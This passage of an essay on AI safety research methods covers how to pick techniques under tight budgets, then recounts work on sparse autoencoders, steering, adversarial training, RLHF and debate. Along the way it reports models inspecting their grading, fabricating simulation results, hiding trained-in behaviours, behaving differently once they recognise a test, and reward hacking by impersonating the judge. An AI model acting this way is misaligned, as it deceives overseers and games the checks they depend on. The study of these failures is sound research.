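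1. Divide the budget equally among the rounds.
2. In each round, divide that round's share equally among the remaining candidates and test them.
3. Drop the worse half.
4. Repeat until one candidate is left.

Suppose the honesty team has 16 methods. One removes 6 points of deception and the other 15 do nothing. With 3,200 conversations per model and four rounds, each round gets 800. If the team ranks the methods by each round's new results, the best one has these chances:

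| Round | Methods | Conversations per model for each | Standard error (points) | Chance that the best method survives the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 50 | 7.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 5.3 | 85% |
| 3 | 4 | 200 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 4 | 2 | 400 | 2.6 | 95% |

Successive halving keeps the best method through all four rounds about 57% of the time. If the team had given every method 200 conversations and picked the highest estimate, it would have chosen correctly about 46% of the time. Successive halving is better but still unreliable here. About half of its failures happen in the first round, when the best method's 6-point advantage is smaller than the standard error, and eliminated methods are not tested again.

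The team could avoid most of these early losses without spending more. The untreated model is the same for every method, so the team doesn't need it to rank them. If all 1,600 conversations in the first round go to the trained models, each method gets 100, and the chance of losing the best one falls from 22% to about 5%. The team still needs to compare the winner with the untreated model at the end, because successive halving always produces a winner, even if none of the methods works.

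A method with a larger effect is also much less likely to drop out early. In the original design, one that removed 15 points would have only about a 3% chance of dropping out in the first round.

Researchers have modified the procedure in several ways. Hyperband, described in *Iterative Deepening Hyperband* (2023), runs successive halving several times with different numbers of candidates. Some runs test many candidates briefly, and others test a few at length. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) ranks candidates by their expected value after combining the data with a prior. If sample sizes are equal, the prior changes the ranking only when the team has reason to expect more from some candidates than from others.

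*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that successive halving depends on candidates ranking similarly in cheap tests and expensive ones. If the early rounds use a small model and the last one a large model, the procedure can consistently discard a method that only works at scale, even with more data from the early rounds. A team that suspects some methods only work at scale could let one or two of them skip those rounds.

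### Bandits and the cost of testing on real users

Successive halving comes from research on multi-armed bandits, a problem named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide their plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. Most bandit methods try to maximise total winnings, so they shift play towards the leading machine as evidence comes in.

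In most safety pilots, the team cares only about which method it ends up with, because a deceptive answer in a simulated conversation harms nobody. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos study this problem in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, counting as loss only the gap between the best option and the one finally chosen. A team that used an ordinary bandit method for its pilots would spend too much on the current leader and learn too little about the other candidates.

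Outcomes during the test matter again when developers experiment on real users. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a safety monitor and will then use one of them for the rest of the model's deployment. Each test conversation that gets the worse monitor is a real loss. Marketers call this "test and roll". They try both options on some customers, then give the better one to everyone else.

Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, prove that with two options it is never best to test on more than a third of a fixed population. Let N be the population, m the number in the test, half of whom get each option, and d the difference between the two options. The loss, compared with giving everyone the better option from the start, is

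loss = m × d/2 + (N − m) × d × chance of choosing the worse option

When d is tiny compared with the noise, the test raises the chance of choosing correctly above 50% by an amount proportional to √m. The remaining N − m people benefit from this, so the gain is proportional to (N − m)√m, which is highest at m = N/3. Larger differences are easier to detect, so the best test size is smaller.

A third is therefore an upper limit, and often far too much. If one monitor lets through deception in 20% of conversations and the other in about 15%, the best test uses about a quarter of a population of 1,000, but only 6% of a population of 20,000. Kawato and Sakaguchi also simulated a choice for 20,000 people using data from an American job-training experiment. Testing on half of them instead of a third lowered the chance of choosing the worse option from 18.7% to 14.5%, but the total loss increased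 because more people received the worse option during the test.

Feit and Berman (2019), in *Test & Roll*, found the best test size for teams that have a prior. For large populations, that size grows only with the square root of the population. If the difference between the monitors has a prior standard deviation of 3 points, and each conversation is as noisy as in the honesty pilot, their formula gives about 2,100 test conversations out of 20,000, or 17,000 out of a million. As the expected difference shrinks, the formula approaches a third of the population. Kawato and Sakaguchi later showed that the same limit holds without any prior.

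Their theorem assumes a single test with equal groups, approximately normal errors, and a rule of choosing whichever option did better. It also assumes the only downside of testing is that some people get the worse option. With three or more options, the limit is above a third if all are equally noisy. If their noise can differ even slightly, there is no limit.

The theorem fits research budgets poorly. The money a team spends on pilots is not part of the population that later benefits, and test conversations are usually simulated. The result also remains useful for later models, so the relevant population may be enormous. The theorem therefore does not imply that a laboratory should spend at most a third of its safety budget on testing. It does apply to live trials of two safeguards on a model with a short life. If the developer will replace the model after 12 months and use is steady, a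 trial of all users that lasts more than four months is too long.

### The case for fat tails in safety research

Karnofsky, whose defence of shrinkage helped shape GiveWell's approach, later argued for betting on rare successes, which he called hits-based giving. He was writing in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving. He compared some kinds of philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He argued that a funder who demanded strong evidence and a high chance of success would have missed opportunities such as supporting the research behind the Green Revolution in agriculture and the development of the contraceptive pill.

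Karnofsky's examples show that very large successes happen, but not how often, because he picked them knowing how they had turned out. Nobody appears to have estimated the tail exponent for safety techniques, and the data to do so may not exist. Azevedo and colleagues had well over a thousand comparable experiments and still warned that rough estimates of the tail rested on few observations. If one safety technique in 50 were a breakthrough, there would be a 36% chance that an archive of 50 pilots contained none. An apparent breakthrough may also fail to hold up, as when the gain from the method in Anthropic's April experiment disappeared on a production model.

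A model that deceives people in 20% of conversations can't improve by more than 20 percentage points, so effects measured this way can't have a fat tail in the strict sense. The rare-breakthrough prior also has a maximum, which is why splitting the budget further eventually stops helping in the table. If safety research does have a fat tail, it is in the value of a technique, for example because one method works on every later model or prevents a catastrophe.

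That is a problem for anyone who uses hits-based giving to defend small pilots. Testing many ideas lightly works at Bing because a very valuable idea has a large effect on the metric being tested. But a safety technique that would help only in far more capable models may look ordinary in 100 conversations with a small one. A funder may then have good reason to support many approaches, but small pilots won't show which one works.

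Critics can also object that fat tails can excuse any weak result, since supporters can always say the next result might be the breakthrough. People whose own projects are at stake have a reason to say so. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) points out that research on A/B tests mostly leaves out the self-interest of the people who propose and run experiments.

The objection counts against the excuse but not the theory. If the pilot could have detected a breakthrough, a modest result is worse news under a fat-tailed prior than under a bell curve. Supporters can still argue that the pilot couldn't have detected one, but then they can't use the modest result as evidence, and the technique is again one untested idea among many. A funder can hold them to this by asking, before the pilot, how large an effect a breakthrough would produce in it.

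## Safety techniques whose early promise faded

In 2023 two groups of researchers published work using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to translate a language model's internal activity into concepts that people can read. Laboratories spent more than a year improving SAEs and applying them to larger models before careful comparisons with simpler tools became common. SAEs did poorly in those comparisons, and they now have a much smaller role than their supporters had hoped.

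### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, with one number from each artificial neuron. Single neurons are hard to interpret because the same one often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. These patterns overlap, but they interfere little with each other when only a few concepts are active at once.

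An SAE tries to recover these patterns. One part, the encoder, turns the activation x into a much longer list z that consists mostly of zeros. The other part, the decoder, uses z to build an approximation x̂ of the original activation. In the basic version, training makes this sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then name each entry, or "feature", based on the texts that activate it most strongly. They don't have to specify the concepts in advance, so an SAE might reveal a dangerous one that nobody had thought of.

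Nobody knows a model's true concepts, so researchers can't check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found them. Instead, they mostly judged SAEs by reconstruction error and by whether the features seemed meaningful.

### From one layer to a commercial model

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a one-layer language model. They split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had introduced much the same method a few weeks earlier.

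Eight months after the one-layer result, the Anthropic team reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They extracted up to 34 million features, some related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. Artificially strengthening a feature changed the model's behaviour in ways that fitted the feature's name. The pilot result had carried over from a tiny model to a very large one, a step at which many techniques fail.

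Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they could not rigorously tell whether the features faithfully described the model's computations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argued that the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature gave a false sense of precision. The name came from the examples that activated the feature most strongly, but most of the time when the feature was active, the text had nothing to do with the bridge.

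OpenAI also trained SAEs on GPT-4, and in a 2024 progress update Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described significant tactical errors in its 2024 work, including in how it had measured progress. The researchers had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but they didn't know how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They felt that in the first six months after the one-layer result they had learned little about whether SAEs could provide what they wanted.

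### The test on harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious safety problems, they should already make some practical task easier. They chose to test SAEs on detecting whether a user's request had a harmful purpose.

The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The SAE version used the same kind of classifier but gave it only one or a few SAE features. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data and the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

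The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless requests that looked harmful. Each probe's score was the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

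The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of on the original activations. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE was discarding information that the probe needed, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed the loss.

SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One feature responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before the main comparison, which also helped the linear probe. The comparison therefore slightly understates the value of SAEs, although the team thought it could have found the flaws by other means.

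### Gains that vanished against better baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. They tested whether someone who already had five standard methods would gain anything from also having SAE probes available. For each task, they picked the best method on one set of data and scored it on another, so the winner's curse couldn't inflate the result.

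Under ordinary conditions, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no overall improvement when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

Feature-based detectors often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. For example, a feature that seemed to represent living rooms scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences, because it had responded more to the English words than to the concept.

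An apparent gain for sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes shrank when researchers gave the standard methods the same improvement. When both used only the activation at the end of each text, the SAE probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. Letting the SAE probes use the whole text raised their win rate to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the standard methods could use the whole text too.

A 2024 Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest two explanations for this advantage. The study's only dataset may have been one of the few that favour SAEs, and the competing probe used a poor method of combining information from across the text.

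SAEs also seemed better at finding errors in datasets. One feature identified ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical in a well-known dataset. The researchers later found that an ordinary classifier could identify such sentences too. They concluded that competing methods deserve as much effort as the new one.

The same study also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Designs had improved on the field's own measures over that period, but newer ones did only slightly better as probes, and the trend was not statistically significant.

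### Why DeepMind did not rely on its own result

Smith and colleagues called their result disheartening, but not enough on its own to justify a change of direction. SAEs might have been unsuited to the task. "Harmful intent" may not correspond to a few simple concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE could lose to a probe that combines many concepts. They said they had become less sure that an ideal SAE should beat a probe.

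The wider pattern of results persuaded the team. Other projects had reported poor results for SAEs in probing, in steering a model's behaviour and in removing dangerous knowledge from it. Most of the successes with a clear comparison involved rather contrived tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find cases where they beat simpler methods.

A pattern of losses matters more than any one result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a transformative technique would lose a comparison like this 40% of the time and a mediocre one 90% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that SAEs are transformative should lower that to 31% after one loss and to 8% after three independent losses.

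These losses were not fully independent. Two of the DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the 113-task study, and a third, Arthur Conmy, worked on the project about removing knowledge, so the studies could share mistakes. But these researchers had put a lot of work into SAEs and had little reason to want them to fail.

The team stopped prioritising basic SAE research and turned to comparing models before and after training, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length. It speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but kept them as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour, finding flaws in datasets and suggesting hypotheses, where researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise describes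 unsupervised discovery as the clearest advantage of SAEs, since simple probes often do as well or better when labelled examples exist.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Some 2026 research is even less favourable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check what SAEs recovered. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. All four had reconstruction scores that researchers would normally consider reasonably good.

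They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. On a scale from 0 to 1, these partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 in probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 in editing a model's knowledge.

This result shows that a good score on the standard tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's real concepts. It doesn't prove that normal SAEs learn nothing, because each feature's direction in one of the handicapped versions could still turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions.

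The standard tests are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four similar SAE designs three times each, with different random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish the designs with confidence. On nine measures, each seed produced a different winner, which would happen 38% of the time on any given measure if the scores were pure noise. A researcher who trained each design once could easily have picked a winner by luck. Worse, on two families of measures, an SAE's score fell at some settings as training continued.

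SAEs also did poorly in a more practical test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and to deny them when asked. An AI investigator then tried to identify each behaviour with different tools. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. SAEs added little for any type of model. The best tool, which had another model generate varied text for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58%. SAEs are supposed to be good at finding unknown behaviour, so this result counts against them more than being beaten at probing does. However, the study tested only one way of presenting SAE features to one investigator.

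The best evidence for SAEs comes from their use at Anthropic. While training Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic used SAE features to monitor samples of the model's work for signs of deception, cheating and other problems. The system flagged a transcript when a relevant feature was unusually active, and people reviewed the most worrying groups of flagged transcripts. In one case, a feature for "strategic manipulation" became active as the model searched for files that would reveal how its task was graded. Anthropic says it sometimes corrected training problems it found this way.

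So SAEs can find real problems in a leading model. But Anthropic's account doesn't compare them with linear probes on the same transcripts, so a simpler tool may have found the same problems. By September 2026, the internal analysis section of Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.1 described a different tool, the natural language autoencoder. It is trained to describe an activation in words so that a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. Because this training again measures reconstruction, the new tool needs the practical comparisons that SAEs lacked for so long.

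Researchers could have tested SAEs with less compute in 2023 by running a check like that of Korznikov and colleagues on a small model. Each SAE in that study took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor. Researchers could also have compared an early SAE with a linear probe on one labelled task, using unfamiliar test data. If the SAE had done worse, that would not have justified abandoning SAEs, but it would have given laboratories early evidence that lower reconstruction error might not make them more useful.

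### Finding beliefs without labels

Linear probes need labelled examples, which people can't supply when they don't know the right answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a label-free way to find out which statements a model represents as true.

Their method takes a yes-or-no question and writes it twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A probe reads the model's activations and gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training minimises

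(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second is small when the probe is confident. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than prompting the models directly. It also stayed accurate when prompts encouraged the models to answer wrongly, which suggested it might work on a model that was lying.

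A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that many things besides beliefs satisfy the formula. Suppose a probe's output depends only on whether the question has an even number of letters. If the number is even, the probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0. If it's odd, the probe does the reverse. Both terms of the formula are zero in either case, so this useless probe scores as well as a perfect detector of beliefs.

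The method tended to find whichever yes-or-no feature was most prominent in the activations. When the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt, it could learn to detect which word was present instead of the answer. It could also learn to report an invented character's opinion if the prompts included one.

The original gain was probably real, since truth may well have been the most prominent feature in those datasets. But the method would be of little use with a deceptive model, in which another feature, such as what a user wants to hear, might be more prominent. Adding irrelevant words to one dataset or working through the formula by hand would have exposed this weakness in 2022 with almost no effort.

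Researchers are still trying in 2026 to find what a model knows but doesn't say. In one of Anthropic's tests, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported results from a simulation it had never run. A natural language autoencoder described the model's activations at that point as representing an invented experiment. Anthropic has warned that such descriptions can include false details, so researchers still need independent evidence to confirm the descriptions.

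### Steering vectors

Steering vectors are fixed patterns that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that adding the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", could change the tone of its writing. The method needed no training and only a few examples, so it looked like an easy way to make models more honest or less harmful.

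In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues studied how steering vectors affected individual prompts. The effect varied widely, and for some behaviours the vector pushed many responses in the wrong direction. A pilot that reported only the average effect would have missed this variation, although the researchers would already have had the data to check for it. Some vectors also stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

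In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a large test of methods for controlling models and detecting concepts in them. Prompting the model to include a concept worked better than every steering method they tried. Early demonstrations had mostly compared steered models with unsteered ones, although a written instruction would have been an easy baseline to add in 2023.

Steering is still useful where instructions don't work well. Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. Google DeepMind recounts that Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a steering vector, and the model then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite the work that had gone into them.

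Results in 2026 have depended heavily on how researchers build and apply the vector. In the study of models with hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator a vector meant to make the models more honest, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Two months later, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a better set of examples and applied the vector differently. It reported a success rate of 83 to 91% on part of the same benchmark, compared with 35 to 39% for the original honesty tool on those models.

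That part of the benchmark contains the easier models, on which the best tool that didn't use the model's internals had already reached 83 to 87%. The new version therefore made steering competitive but not clearly better. Still, the first test had covered only one poor version of honesty steering, so rejecting the technique on that result would have been premature.

Steering also nearly became a product safeguard. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced that it would sometimes steer the model without telling users, to avoid helping them develop competing frontier models. It changed the policy within 48 hours after strong criticism. The main complaint was about secrecy, so the reversal is little evidence of how well the steering worked.

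### Redwood's adversarial training project

In 2021, Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, set out to make one kind of failure extremely rare. Its model continued fictional stories, and a second model, the classifier, was supposed to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. The fictional injuries stood in for a catastrophe that an AI system must never cause. In a process called adversarial training, paid contractors searched for examples that fooled the classifier, and the researchers trained it on those examples.

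*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2022) reported that, after adversarial training, contractors needed about twice as long to find a new failure in the classifier. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool that helped them search, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary text.

Later that year, Redwood's researchers published a much more critical assessment and said the tone of their first announcement had been too positive. They had hoped for a system in which no one could find a failure, but they still found some just by sampling ordinary stories. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of these failures or eliminated very obvious ones. The researchers thought poor choices in their training process might have been to blame, so they didn't take the result as proof that the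 approach couldn't work. They valued the project mainly for what it had taught them.

An early check of ordinary samples could have shown that the classifier was becoming harder to attack without becoming more reliable, but it would have required a large sample if failures were rare. If failures occurred in 1 of every 1,000 passages, a test with 80% power to detect a halving of that rate would need about 47,000 passages from each version. The project understandably relied on the time contractors needed to find a failure, which was much easier to measure. A team could start with a more common failure, such as one that occurs 5% of the time, for which the same test would need about 900 passages per version.

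Adversarial training remains in use. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to teach their 56 models to conceal their behaviours. The models then confessed much less often, but the best investigating tool still identified the behaviour more than half the time. As in Redwood's project, the training made failures harder to find without eliminating them. Monitoring can be useful even if the monitored model is unreliable, and by 2026 Redwood was helping to develop LinuxArena, which tests whether a monitor notices when an AI agent secretly does something harmful.

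### Telling the causes apart

When a promising result fades, people often assume that it was a fluke. Repeating the original test is the best way to find out.

| Cause | Result of repeating the original test | When the benefit disappears | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Usually smaller or absent | In the repeat itself | Rankings of similar SAE designs |
| Weak baseline | About the same | When a simple rival gets equal care | SAE probes; steering compared with written prompts |
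| Narrow test | About the same | On other data or another measure | Belief-finding without labels; Redwood's classifier |
| Failure to transfer | About the same | On a larger model or in real use | The agents' method that failed on Claude Sonnet 4 |

Chance seems to have played only a small part in these cases. It affected the choice between similar SAE designs, but it doesn't explain why SAE probes did worse than linear probes on so many tasks, or why the belief-finding method could learn to detect an irrelevant word. A larger version of each original study would probably have confirmed its result and encouraged more investment. The tests that changed people's minds used a stronger baseline, unfamiliar data or a measure closer to the real goal, and several needed no more data than the first study.

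These cases can't show how common each cause is, because this section includes only techniques that disappointed. Researchers also publish some kinds of failure more readily than others. If a technique fails when researchers privately repeat a small pilot, the failure may never appear in print, so chance is probably a more common cause than the published record suggests.

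## Safety techniques whose early promise held or returned

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began with simulated robots and video games in 2017. Within five years OpenAI was using it to make language models follow instructions, and it is now a standard part of training chatbots. Debate between models failed its first tests with human judges but did better after researchers changed the design.

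### Human feedback, from robots to chatbots

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and training favours those that earn a high score, called the reward. For many goals, nobody knows how to write a formula for the right score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had a second network, the reward model, learn the score from people's choices. Three processes run side by side:

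1. The model acts, and training pushes it towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly.
2. A person watches two clips of the behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit all the choices so far.

If the reward model gives the clips total scores of A and B, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

e^A / (e^A + e^B)

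A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance.

The robot tasks and games already had true scores, which the researchers hid from the model, so they could compare it with a model trained on the true score. That is a much more demanding baseline than an untrained model. People made 700 comparisons for each robot task. Five hours of human time or less was enough for the model to learn most of the tasks, and on some it did better than the one trained on the true score. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they had no scoring formula.

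Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, moved to summarising Reddit posts, a task with no true score. They collected about 65,000 comparisons and trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

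The researchers also addressed two problems that could have made the method look better than it was. In an earlier project with a similar method, the judges had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. This time the researchers trained the hired judges more closely and found that they agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The second problem was that the trained models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the larger model's preference rate by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of the method's lead over imitation at that size, so the method still had a clear advantage.

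*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the test from one task to a broad range of written requests, and to a model with 175 billion parameters. People preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples, so about two-fifths of InstructGPT's lead over an even split came from a weak baseline.

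All three studies tested the claim that people's comparisons can replace a score that nobody can write down. The test got harder with each study, moving from a task where the researchers knew the true score to one where only people could judge the result, and then to whatever users might ask. The effects were also large compared with chance error, so nobody had to decide on the next stage from an inconclusive result, such as a p-value of 0.11.

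By 2026, the method was an established part of training, though AI models now do some of the judging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that developers rely heavily on human labels, model ratings or both where a program can't check the answer.

But people preferring a model's answers doesn't make the model honest. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if the people giving feedback can't tell true answers from false ones, training will reward answers that merely sound true, and one result is flattery. OpenAI described a sign of this in 2017, when a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because the people making them saw only the camera's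 view. The three studies also didn't test whether a model would seek reward at the expense of what its users wanted, as later versions of o3 did in the experiment with opposing beliefs about the grader.

### Debate after two null results

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise models that know more than their judges. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. For this to work, lying must be harder than exposing a lie.

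Early tests of debate used people in every role. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers argued for the right or wrong answer to questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw short quotations the writers had chosen, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made judges more accurate, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

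The obvious objection to the earlier result was that the writers had not answered each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges answered correctly about 72% of the time with the arguments and 75% without them, a difference that was not significant. The researchers concluded that debate was not a helpful format for such questions, although the earlier paper had warned that its result was not strong evidence against debate in general.

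Two members of that team then worked with Michael and colleagues on a different design. The judges could not read the story at all. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debating team, could show them short quotations that software had verified. Judges could ask questions and continue the debate for as long as they liked, though continuing slightly lowered their score. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which a judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

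A sceptic could reasonably have called the evidence weak. The difference had a standard error of about 5 points and a p-value of 0.04, and barely significant estimates tend to be too high. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got AI debaters to work. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Model judges favoured long answers and answers in particular positions, so they also limited the length of the arguments and showed these judges each debate in both orders. Human judges again did 10 points better with debate than with consultancy.

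| Study | What judges could see without help | Correct without arguments | Correct with one adviser | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | The story, for up to 5 minutes, and quotations | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Only the question and two answers | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Only the question and two answers | 60% | 78% | 88% |
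| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Only the question and two answers | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues thought three changes might explain why their result differed from those of 2022: longer debates, questions from the judge and a larger gap in knowledge. They had made all three at once, so they couldn't tell from their data which ones mattered. Later studies suggest the first two mattered little. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did equally well whether or not they could ask questions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were as accurate after one round of debate as after two.

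That leaves the knowledge gap and the debaters' skill. In 2022, the judges could look for the answer themselves, so the debaters had little to add. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but that more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

The knowledge gap also makes the later results look better than they are. A judge who starts with no text gains from any relevant quotation, as judges did in the first 2022 study, so the rise from 60% to 88% isn't all due to argument. Consultancy is a better comparison because the adviser can also quote from the story, but the judge hears only one side. The 2024 self-play study included a fairer version, in which two advisers argued for opposite answers without responding to each other. Debate beat a single adviser by 9 points on both easy and hard questions, but it beat two separate advisers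 by only 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from hearing both sides, and much less from the exchange between them.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the judge couldn't see the source text. On the other tasks it had a small advantage or none. So the 2022 studies were misleading about debate in general but roughly right about judges who can see all the evidence.

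Work in 2026 has begun to explain when debate helps such judges. Elasky and colleagues gave judges the full problem and a proposed answer in programming or logic, and let a critic agree or disagree with the answer. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and judges tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a team could check both conditions cheaply before paying for a larger study of debate.

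All these studies used debate to help a judge, but debate was originally meant for training models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its answers contained passages in which it posed as the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the same model to act as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed near its peak. Accuracy reached 77.3% when they trained with an automatic answer checker.

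The stability matters more than the 2-point gain because, on problems where nobody can check the answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop.

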